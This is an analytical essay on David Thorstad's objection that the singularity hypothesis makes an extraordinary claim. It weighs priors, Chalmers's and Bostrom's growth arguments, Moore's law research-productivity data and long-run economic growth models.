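# Thorstad's extraordinary-claims objection to the singularity hypothesis

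## The objection and the growth claim it targets

The singularity hypothesis is the prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become able to improve their own design, that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level, and that human history will change fundamentally. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

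The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later defended the hypothesis at length, and Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made it a premise of the best-known argument that AI could end humanity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad gave five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow as fast, or for as long, as the hypothesis requires. His first and most general reason is that the claim that such growth will occur is extraordinary, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what growth he means, and on why anyone should think it improbable before looking at the evidence.

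### What the hypothesis claims

Thorstad takes his definition of a singularity hypothesis from an anthology that Eden and colleagues edited in 2012. Under this definition, a singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves. The discontinuity is a point after which machines control humanity's fate. People might live on as digital copies of themselves, or the machines might make them extinct or irrelevant. Thorstad relies on advocates of the hypothesis for how much growth this would take. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, and Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human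 as that human is beyond a mouse.

For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level, so rapid progress up to that level would not refute him. His objection also does not depend on the word "intelligence". In an interview that Jacob Haimes recorded in October 2025 for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, he agreed with Chalmers that if performance on a composite of IQ tests, reasoning tests and benchmarks climbed at an accelerating rate to far above the human level, the worry would be the same whatever the quantity was called.

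What he disputes is the shape of the curve. Write A for the level of intelligence. One equation covers the kinds of growth at issue:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises, k is a positive constant, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly that speed depends on the current level of A. At p = 0 the speed is constant and growth is linear. At p = 1 the speed is proportional to the level, so growth is exponential, with A rising by a constant percentage each year and every doubling taking the same time. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. With p = 2 it takes half as long, so if the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the endless series of doublings fits into four years. The curve has a vertical asymptote at that date. No real quantity reaches infinity, so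 a hyperbolic model can be accurate only for a limited time, and much of the argument is about how long that would be.

Thorstad gives two examples of exponential growth. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same rise would take twenty years, since a thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. He calls sustained exponential growth a very strong assumption, but thinks it is often too slow for what people mean by an intelligence explosion, which is why most authors assume faster growth. In the p = 2 example, the first doubling also takes two years, but intelligence completes its thousandfold rise about a day and a half before the four years are up.

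Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, because each year adds more than the last. Its rate is constant in relative terms, the usual measure, because a rise from 1 to 2 counts as the same growth as a rise from 2 to 4. Only hyperbolic growth accelerates on both measures.

Thorstad drew a further distinction in May 2024, in the comments under Harris's *Summary* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper. Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch AI, had argued that standard economic models predict much faster growth once AI can do most work, perhaps ten times today's rate in the leading economies. Thorstad replied that this would be accelerated growth, meaning that the rate has jumped to a higher level, whereas the singularity hypothesis is about accelerating growth, where the rate itself keeps rising. In the equation, a jump in k is enough for accelerated growth, but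 accelerating growth requires p above 1. Sevilla had also said that the models can produce hyperbolic growth, and the distinction does not answer that point. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, suggested reading the hypothesis as a forecast that the economy will grow more than tenfold within a decade. Steady growth of 26 percent a year would achieve that, with no acceleration after the initial jump. Such a decade would be unprecedented for any economy, but it is not the claim Thorstad set out to attack.

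### The argument itself

Thorstad makes the objection in a single paragraph, Section 3.1 of the paper. He targets the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will undergo a sustained period of "exponential or hyperbolic growth", lasting at least until machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. He calls this claim extraordinary and says its advocates must give "many excellent reasons" to think that these unusual growth rates describe the actual future of AI. Until they give such reasons, he thinks low credence is appropriate. He does not think it is enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that present evidence doesn't rule it out, or to offer "a few suggestive considerations".

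Thorstad's ninth footnote defines an extraordinary claim as an implausible one, meaning one with a low prior probability (its probability before anyone considers the evidence in question). The maxim then means that an implausible claim needs strong evidence before it acquires significant credibility. The objection is therefore about where the burden of proof lies, and Thorstad notes that it does not imply that the growth is impossible.

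Thorstad added the footnote late, and he also softened other wording. In the abstract of the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". He recommended "very low credence" in the working paper and dropped the "very" in the published paper. He also wrote in the working paper that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, and the published sentence adds in parentheses that others may disagree. "Undersupported" is easier to defend because it requires only that the evidence so far is weak. "Implausible" is a judgement on the claim itself, and section 3.1 still depends on that judgement.

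The maxim is much older than the debate about AI. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traced its popularity to the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Broca's Brain* (1979). Marcello Truzzi had written a near-identical line in 1975, and Laplace a similar one in the early nineteenth century. The idea goes back to eighteenth-century disputes about miracles, in which Arthur Ashley Sykes wrote of "extraordinary proof" in 1740 and David Hume, in 1748, asked readers to weigh testimony for a miracle against all the contrary experience.

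Deming thinks people misuse the maxim. Following Hume, he would reserve "extraordinary" for claims that a mass of direct observation contradicts, such as a stone hanging in the air when someone lets go of it. A claim that is merely new does not qualify. His example is the heavier-than-air flying machine, which falling stones did not discredit because stones have no engines or wings. By this test the singularity hypothesis is novel but not extraordinary, since nobody has watched a long series of self-improving AI systems stall. But the test is too strict to be of much use. Deming wants the earlier trials to match the new one in every respect, and almost no forecast about a new technology would count as extraordinary on those terms. Thorstad's footnote offers a better definition because it lets evidence from similar cases count, though he then has to explain where the low prior comes from.

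### How much evidence would be enough

Given the footnote, we can express the demand arithmetically using Bayes's rule. Under this rule, the odds on a claim after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the prior probability of the singularity hypothesis is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 999 to bring the hypothesis to even odds. Evidence with a ratio of 10, which would be a respectable result in many fields, raises the probability to only about 1 percent. If the prior is instead 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, even odds require a ratio of 19, and evidence with a ratio of 10 raises the probability to about 34 percent. Someone who starts from the lower prior can therefore agree that the evidence is good and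 still ignore the hypothesis, while someone who starts from the higher prior cannot.

Several weaker pieces of evidence can together amount to "extraordinary evidence", which fits Thorstad's request for many excellent reasons. Three independent pieces with a likelihood ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000, enough to raise even the 1-in-1,000 prior to about 50%. But independence is hard to achieve, and three growth models that share a doubtful assumption provide little more evidence than one.

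Thorstad has described the problem in similar terms. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, Pierson and Gibert pointed out to him that some extraordinary claims come true. Someone in 1750 who predicted moon landings and the end of smallpox, they said, would have had little evidence. He agreed, and said that what matters is how likely a searcher is to recognise a needle in a haystack and how likely they are to mistake hay for a needle. Those two probabilities make up the likelihood ratio. He worries that in forecasts of this kind, the second is not much smaller than the first.

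### Where the low prior comes from

Thorstad never puts a number on the prior. When Pierson and Gibert asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said that he just means implausible, and that if someone asks why, "we're mostly back to priors". In an earlier essay in *Epistemics*, Thorstad (2023) counted ambitious expectations about the growth of AI among claims that "most observers regard as extraordinary". This is a claim about what most observers believe, and those who accept the hypothesis can reply that they don't share that view.

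The usual way to choose a starting probability is to use a base rate, found by counting similar cases. Thorstad does this for human extinction. He told Pierson and Gibert that he could name only one mammal species that a pandemic has wiped out, a rat on a single island, which is a reason to assign a low initial probability to a pandemic that kills everyone. He makes no such count for the growth of intelligence. He comes closest in his paper when he remarks that many quantities grow rapidly for a time and then flatten out, as world population is doing.

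The right prior for the growth claim depends on the reference class. Among all processes that have ever grown quickly, hyperbolic growth through three or more orders of magnitude is very rare, and a prior of 1 in 1,000 looks fair. If the class is technologies, the exponential half of the claim no longer looks strange. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors on the best circuits went from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. That is about 25 doublings in fifty years, or one every two years, which is exponential growth across seven orders of magnitude. (He denies that intelligence rose in step with transistors, but that is a separate argument.) Another possible class is technologies that do the research on their own successors, but it has no completed cases and so supports neither a tiny prior nor a large one. A commenter on *Summary*, Nicholas Kruus's earlier forum post about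 the paper, preferred the world economy as the comparison and thought the continuation of its long-run pattern not extraordinary at all.

Section 3.1 joins exponential and hyperbolic growth with an "or", though hyperbolic growth is a much stronger claim. A low prior is much easier to justify for sustained hyperbolic growth than for exponential growth. Thorstad mostly seems to mean hyperbolic growth, since he told Haimes that advocates typically have growth with a finite-time asymptote in mind.

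One can also argue for a low prior without a reference class, because the hypothesis requires four things to happen together. AI systems must come to improve themselves, the improvement must accelerate, the acceleration must last, and the result must transform history. If each step has an even chance given the ones before it, the hypothesis has a probability of about 6 percent. That is low enough to give the maxim some force, but far above 1 in 1,000. A prior that low requires treating self-improving AI as an ordinary growth process, and the dispute is about whether it is one.

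In his remaining four reasons, Thorstad argues first that good ideas become harder to find, so each further improvement takes more research. Second, he argues that one bottleneck, a component that nobody can speed up, is enough to slow the whole process. Third, he argues that physical constraints such as energy, capital and the size of atoms rule out ways to keep growing. Fourth, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, so exponential gains in hardware have brought at best linear gains in performance.

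Sustained rapid growth is presumably rare because growing things run into harder problems, bottlenecks and physical limits. A prior based on this rarity already includes at least three of the four reasons, so a reader who lowers it again for each of them counts those reasons twice. The error can be large. If, for illustration, the prior is 5 percent and each of the four reasons halves the odds, the probability falls to about 0.3 percent, and reaching even odds then requires a likelihood ratio of 304. If the prior already included three of the reasons, only one halving is legitimate, the probability is about 2.6 percent, and the required ratio is 38.

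Thorstad does not say whether he intends the maxim as an independent reason for doubt or as a description of the burden of proof, which the other four reasons make heavy. He lists it as one of five reasons, which suggests that it adds something of its own. But he also writes that the reasons together place a burden on advocates, and in a reply to Sevilla under Harris's post he said that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, only one of the grounds for wanting a strong argument. The second reading is safer. It leaves the maxim with little force of its own, so anyone who answers the other four reasons has mostly answered it too.

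### Why the growth must be "sustained"

A commenter under Kruus's post asked where the word "sustained" had come from and whether it meant five years or a hundred. The commenter thought a few days of an intelligence explosion would be plenty. Thorstad answered that the hypothesis requires sustained growth because it posits a discontinuity. Accelerating growth that soon stops looks like world population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but nothing like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. He said that positing one or a few sudden leaps to superintelligence would remove the need for sustained growth, but would be harder to defend and would give up recursive self-improvement, on which the hypothesis has traditionally rested. In that process, AI systems help to build better AI systems that do the same.

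The two partly misunderstood each other about duration. Growth has to continue through orders of magnitude, but on a hyperbolic curve most of that growth can happen in very little time, even a few days if they include enough doublings.

The commenter's rejoinder was better. The commenter argued that the discontinuity comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own future, and asked where on an exponential curve through the human level Thorstad would place the event horizon. Thorstad responded to the commenter's question about energy but not to this one. The answer affects the prior, because if passing the human level by a modest margin is enough to transform history, the hypothesis needs far fewer doublings than a climb from mouse to human suggests, and the growth claim becomes less extraordinary. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson take this approach in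 *Rebooting the singularity* with their weak singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad, speaking to Haimes, dismissed as "an entirely different claim". He is entitled to target the strong claim, but an objection to it does not lower the probability of the milder one, which may be bad enough for anyone worried about losing control of AI.

### What evidence would convince him

The other challenge came from a user called RobertM, who commented on Harris's post with several arguments for the hypothesis. He wrote that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves. He added that people already know how to train systems that are superhuman in particular domains, such as chess and Go, and that bottlenecks did not prevent this. He also complained that it was unclear what would count as a counterargument to Thorstad's argument, and asked what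 evidence could convince him, short of the singularity itself. Thorstad replied twice to Sevilla in the same thread, but not to RobertM.

In criticising other people's arguments, Thorstad partly indicates what evidence would support the growth claim. On computing power, he invites advocates to supply measures of performance that show consistent exponential increase, and says they have so far offered no plausible ones. He also objects to Bostrom's argument on the grounds that hardware improved only because research effort rose enormously, which implies that steady gains from constant effort would have counted in Bostrom's favour. Researchers can look for both kinds of evidence before any intelligence explosion happens.

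Thorstad asks for evidence that is much harder to provide. He objects that Chalmers's single early episode in computing is local evidence, covering one point on the growth curve when the hypothesis concerns the whole curve. Yet any measurement people make before an intelligence explosion is local in this sense, because the later part of the curve does not exist yet. If only observing the whole curve would satisfy him, then RobertM is right that nothing short of the explosion itself could. A more charitable reading is that he wants measurements over a wide range and an argument that whatever drives the growth will not stop soon afterwards. That is a reasonable request, and people justify most long extrapolations this way. But he never says how wide the range must be or how good the argument must be, and he can't without a number for the prior.

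## The evidence Chalmers and Bostrom offered

Chalmers and Bostrom wrote before anyone had good measurements of AI research, so they relied mostly on argument, but each needed a historical example at a crucial step. Chalmers used Alan Turing's work on the computer, and Bostrom used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad rejects both examples. He is right about Turing, but Moore's law supports fast growth better than he acknowledges.

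### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument into explicit steps. If every generation of machines designs a successor more intelligent by at least some fixed ratio, the series will eventually reach any level of intelligence. At 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations.

Good's argument only works under what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A parody shows that Good's reasoning doesn't establish this thesis. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences pointed out that teachers also teach teachers, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that a teacher who is 10 percent better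 may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. A defender of the intelligence explosion therefore has to show that designing AI differs from teaching in this respect.

Chalmers offers very little evidence that it is. He says that a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would, if anything, bring breakthroughs that make the next gain much larger than 10 percent. His example is the relatively small difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human, which made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

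Thorstad dismisses this early episode as local evidence. It happened while there were still easy discoveries to make and before anyone had run into a bottleneck. People who expect returns to diminish later can accept the example without changing their minds, because an early burst of progress is about as probable if the thesis fails later as if it holds. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the example barely changes the odds.

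Thorstad also objects that Chalmers moves from intelligence to design ability without justification. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers. Chalmers has a partial answer elsewhere in the article, where he shows that the argument doesn't need intelligence. It needs only some ability that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it, and he suggests programming ability. Even then, the Turing example doesn't show amplification, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything and so there was no next generation. Thorstad also doubts that the gap between Turing and the average person was small, since designing a computer is good evidence that it was large.

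### How much Chalmers claims

Thorstad weighs this evidence against a claim of sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth, but Chalmers commits himself to less. He expects human-level AI "within centuries", then allows decades to reach machines more intelligent than any human and decades more to reach superintelligence. He thinks years would not be unreasonable, but his argument doesn't rely on that. He suggests setting superintelligence at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100.

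A hundredfold rise over thirty years requires growth of about 17 percent a year, or a doubling every four and a half years. This is exponential growth, slower than Moore's law, so Chalmers doesn't need hyperbolic growth. He does describe a hyperbolic scenario, in which machines become twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent with every two years of subjective time, and an infinite number of generations fits into four calendar years. But he notes that physics rules out continuing this indefinitely, and his definition of the singularity requires neither the speed-up nor an infinite number of generations.

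Chalmers's conclusion is also conditional. He says superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He lists disasters, lack of motivation, deliberate prevention and shortages of resources such as energy and money. Thorstad counts limits on energy and capital against the singularity hypothesis, but Chalmers already counts them as possible defeaters. Because of this condition, Chalmers needs a further argument to forecast what will happen. He concedes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, and says only that foreseeable energy supplies will probably last for many generations of machines.

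The clause does not cover diminishing returns, because these reduce the capacity itself. Chalmers calls them perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his illustration, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then to 2.5 percent, and over endless generations the gains compound to only about 21 percent. If each gain is nine-tenths of the previous one, the total increase is still less than threefold. But if each gain is 98 percent of the previous one, intelligence eventually rises about 130-fold. It passes the hundredfold mark after about 145 generations, compared with 49 if every gain is 10 percent. Chalmers's argument can therefore still work if diminishing returns are very mild, but the Turing example doesn't show whether gains shrink by 2 percent or 10 percent per generation.

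Chalmers acknowledged this weakness in his reply. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of shrinking improvements may converge to a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require each step to have a minimum size, but he granted that one can question whether such steps will continue. He wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which Thorstad's criticism addresses. He added that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators in the symposium on his article had focused on it.

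Chalmers also has a fallback argument that even if algorithms are close to their limits, machines could still gain in speed and numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. This argument doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis for intelligence, but it does depend on hardware continuing to improve, so evidence about hardware matters more to it than anything about Turing.

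The demand for extraordinary evidence therefore doesn't apply well to Chalmers. He says there is a "prima facie case" for the hypothesis and that people should take it very seriously. In the reply he adds that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it. His evidence may be enough to justify that work, but it isn't enough for a confident forecast.

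### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's argument, from 2014, has more parts and makes a stronger claim. He thinks that once AI reaches the human level, the rise to superintelligence will probably take somewhere between minutes and years. He concedes that the base rate for such a fast transition is zero, since nothing like it has happened before, so he accepts much of what Thorstad says about the prior. He begins with an equation:

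rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines apply to improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Intelligence rises quickly if optimization power is high, recalcitrance is low, or both.

At first, nearly all the effort to improve the system comes from outside it. As the system becomes more capable, it contributes more, until it contributes as much as everyone else combined. Bostrom calls this point the crossover. From then on, any gain in intelligence substantially increases the effort behind the next gain. Bostrom assumes that the system's own optimization power equals its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is also constant, I grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth (p = 1). The doubling time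 could be seconds or decades, depending on the constants.

To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to I. Each unit of improvement then takes less effort as I rises, but each 1 percent improvement takes the same effort, because one unit is a smaller fraction of a larger I. The assumption is therefore weaker than the claim that good ideas become easier to find.

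Let c be the constant effort from outside, and write recalcitrance as 1/(kI), where k is a constant. Before the system contributes anything, the equation is

dI/dt = kcI

This is exponential growth. Bostrom supposes that capacity doubles every 18 months in this phase, which makes kc equal to ln 2/18 per month. Once the system contributes its own effort, I, the equation becomes

dI/dt = kI(c + I)

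At the crossover I equals c, so total effort is already twice what it was. Integrating from that point gives the time in months that the system takes to reach any level I:

t = (18/ln 2) × ln[2I/(I + c)]

Intelligence has doubled when I = 2c, at which point the fraction in brackets is 4/3 and t is 7.5 months. At I = 1,000c, the fraction is 1.998 and t is about 19 hours short of 18 months. The fraction never exceeds 2, however large I becomes, so the curve has a vertical asymptote at month 18. By then the outside effort c is negligible and dI/dt is close to kI², which is the p = 2 case.

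Bostrom presents this as an illustration, and says that growth would slow as the system approached physical limits. But he needs some reason to expect recalcitrance to be low. Thorstad goes through the reasons he gives and sorts them into three groups:

- **Plausible developments that wouldn't take growth very far.** After the first computer emulation of a human brain, engineers could make quick improvements to it. An AI could absorb a huge library. Its owners could buy it more hardware.
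- **Restatements of the hope.** One software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, or general reasoning might pass a threshold and suddenly dominate a system's performance. Thorstad says Bostrom offers no evidence that either is likely.
- **A misreading of history.** Bostrom uses Moore's law to justify the assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I.

The sorting is mostly fair. The library example is also out of date. Bostrom imagined a system that reaches the human level before it has read much, but developers have since trained language models on a large part of the internet well before that point, so a later system can't gain much by reading it for the first time. The Moore's law premise matters most, because the hyperbolic curve depends on it.

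### What Moore's law shows about recalcitrance

Bostrom says that an 18-month doubling would be roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. If roughly constant effort had produced those doublings, recalcitrance would have fallen as 1/I. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

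Bloom and colleagues calculated this figure by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then dividing by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35 percent a year. Each researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to that growth in 2014 as in 1971.

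Bostrom partly anticipated the objection. In an endnote he admits that inputs to the semiconductor industry rose and that Moore's law would look slower after correcting for the increase, but he suggests that software progress may compensate. He gives no figures for software. Thorstad therefore has the stronger argument about constant effort, and he concludes that hardware recalcitrance has been increasing.

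That conclusion does not follow, because the 18-fold rise is in the effort per doubling, while Thorstad defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. A doubling in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, for 18 times the effort. The effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000, a figure that neither Thorstad nor Bostrom calculates.

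The number 18 is roughly three million raised to the power 0.2. If I is the number of transistors, then the effort per doubling rose as I^0.2, and the effort per unit fell as I^−0.8. Bostrom had assumed it fell as I^−1. If research effort grows in proportion to I, as in his model, the speed of growth is proportional to I × I^0.8, or I^1.8. The growth exponent p is therefore about 1.8 instead of 2, and growth is still hyperbolic.

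The correction changes Bostrom's timetable only modestly. Suppose again that, at crossover, outside effort alone would double capacity in 18 months. With recalcitrance falling as I^−0.8, the first doubling takes 8 months instead of 7.5, and capacity reaches its asymptote after about 23.5 months instead of 18.

Bloom and colleagues' estimate agrees with this. Their parameter β, which measures how quickly research productivity falls as a technology advances, is 0.2 for semiconductors. If effort is proportional to I, p equals 2 − β, or 1.8. This confirms the arithmetic but adds no evidence, because they calculated β from the same two growth rates.

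The result holds up under other ways of measuring effort. Depending on which firms and spending they counted, Bloom and colleagues found that effort per doubling rose between 8-fold and 352-fold, which gives a p between about 1.9 and 1.6. They also tried assuming that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so that doubling their number raises output by only about 68 percent. On that assumption, p is about 1.6. For p to fall to 1 in the basic calculation, effort per doubling would have had to rise three-million-fold.

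A more serious worry is that chips may be a poor guide to AI. Their β is far lower than most that Bloom and colleagues estimated. For the US economy β is 3.4, and for one measure of research on corn yields it is 7.2. With values like these, p is negative, and growth slows even if research effort rises in step with the technology. Bostrom's premise holds for semiconductors, but he chose a very favourable technology.

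The record of Moore's law is not local evidence, because the exponential growth lasted for decades. People had to increase their research effort by about 7 percent a year to sustain it, but in an intelligence explosion the AI systems would supply the increase. Thorstad replies that the growth is ending. He reports that most forecasters expect Moore's law to stop this decade or think it already has. Even so, growth through six orders of magnitude would be enough for the singularity hypothesis, which requires two or three.

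### How the measure of intelligence affects the argument

Thorstad's conclusion could still hold if, as he claims, intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, because intelligence could then become more expensive to add even as transistors become cheaper. His main evidence is a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. According to Thorstad, the computing power people applied to each problem grew exponentially, while performance improved only linearly. He also doubts that computers' intelligence grew 33 million-fold in fifty years, as their transistor counts did.

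Whether improvement is linear, however, depends on the scale. Performance in chess and Go is usually measured in Elo ratings, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Chalmers warned in 2010 that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. He so accepted only measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence, but we can't tell by intuition whether Elo or odds is the better measure of chess skill.

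Relabelling the scale can't prevent an explosion, however. If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Growth depends on how much research effort the AI systems supply as hardware improves, and that amount is the same whatever scale we use for their intelligence. Bostrom assumed that optimization power equals intelligence as measured on his own scale. Thorstad keeps this assumption but moves to a scale on which intelligence rises much more slowly. On that scale, the assumption implies that a thousandfold increase in hardware adds only a fixed amount of research effort. He is right that growth would then be slower than exponential, but he gives no evidence that research effort behaves this way.

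On the semiconductor figures, if H is hardware capacity and research effort rises as H^s, then p is 0.8 + s, and growth is hyperbolic whenever s is above 0.2. A thousandfold increase in capacity would then have to raise research effort only about fourfold. That threshold is low, because a thousand times as much hardware can run roughly a thousand times as many copies of the same AI researcher, even if none of them becomes more intelligent. Effort wouldn't rise a thousandfold, because many copies would duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments and factories, but it would have to fall far short of that to miss the threshold.

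Neither the survey nor the history of Moore's law contains a measurement of s. Computers did almost no research of their own in the decades they cover, and a chess rating doesn't show how much a machine can help design the next one. Thorstad asks advocates to explain why more intelligence should proportionally increase the ability to design intelligent systems, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had the data to answer him. But they don't need proportionality, because on the semiconductor figures even a weak dependence of research effort on hardware would be enough for hyperbolic growth.

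## Evidence from the history of economic growth

Moore's law depended on research by people rather than by the chips themselves. In the world economy, the feedback is internal because output supports the people whose ideas raise it. The most direct reply to Thorstad's objection therefore came from the commenter under Kruus's forum post who thought long-run growth was hyperbolic and did not find its continuation extraordinary. The commenter admitted that this would not be a singularity in intelligence, but thought such growth would make a large rise in intelligence unsurprising.

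### Twelve thousand years of output

The commenter's main evidence came from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. Roodman assembled estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the series starts at $1.6 billion (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year) and ends at $73.6 trillion. Output therefore doubled about fifteen and a half times. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken about 775 years, but the last one took 19.

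In Roodman's model, the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, and random shocks such as plagues affect everything after them. He simulated 10,000 histories from the same starting point, and the historical series stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. When he ran the model forward from 2019, output reached infinity on nearly every path, with a median date of 2047 and a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a later forum post, the model gives a 50 percent chance that output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

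Roodman takes the asymptote as a sign that the model must fail before that date, and as a hint that another economic explosion is possible, most plausibly through AI.

The model also fits some periods badly. For each date, Roodman refitted it to the earlier data and checked where the actual figure fell among the simulated paths. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so the Industrial Revolution was a sharper break than the model predicts. The four figures since 1990 were all low in the simulated range. On Roodman's smooth curve towards 2047, output grows about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but actual output only doubled. The curve's growth rate exceeds 6 percent a year by 2019, while actual growth averaged 3.7 percent over those years.

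### One curve or several jumps

Roodman extended older work. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people, which means a growth exponent p of 2. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a similar pattern for output. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson became the first to examine output over such a long period. He instead interpreted the record as a series of exponential phases, each with a steady growth rate that jumped when the next phase began.

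Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the data can support Kremer's pattern. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all trace back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The best-grounded datasets he examined are, if anything, weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

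Garfinkel was mostly testing whether p equals 2. A commenter on the post objected that any p above 1 leads to an asymptote, and estimated a p of about 1.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

Another commenter there agreed that the early figures are too noisy to use, since the apparent acceleration before 1500 could disappear if the population estimate for the year 1 were off by a factor of 1.5. But noisy data are not a reason to prefer jumps between exponential phases either, because three such phases require five parameters (three growth rates and two switching dates), while a single power law requires only two (a constant and an exponent). The commenter added that growth kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better, and that a single exponential fits that period very poorly.

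A more recent fit partly supports both sides. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found a break in world population growth around 1693, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. This finding depends partly on the kind of reconstructed early data that Garfinkel distrusts. From 1700 to 2000, however, population grew about tenfold, following a hyperbola very closely, and departed from it only afterward.

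The evidence for accelerating growth is good for the last few centuries but poor for earlier periods. If Hanson's reading is right, AI could still bring another jump in the growth rate, but in Thorstad's terms that would be accelerated rather than accelerating growth.

### How growth can accelerate while ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's second reason for doubt, that good ideas become harder to find, seems to rule out acceleration. It doesn't if the number of people looking for ideas grows quickly enough. The economist Charles Jones put both effects into one equation in 1995, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI:

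dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is positive, is Bloom and colleagues' measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If L is constant, p is 1 − β, and growth is slower than exponential. If L grows by a constant percentage each year, technology settles into exponential growth. But if L grows in step with A, the term L^λ contributes a further A^λ, and

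p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is then hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. When technology doubles, the number of researchers doubles too. With λ = 0.75, this multiplies their combined output by 1.68, and with β = 0.5, each further percentage gain takes 1.41 times as much work. The growth rate therefore rises by 19 percent, and the next doubling takes 16 percent less time, even though ideas are getting harder to find. With β = 1 instead, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last.

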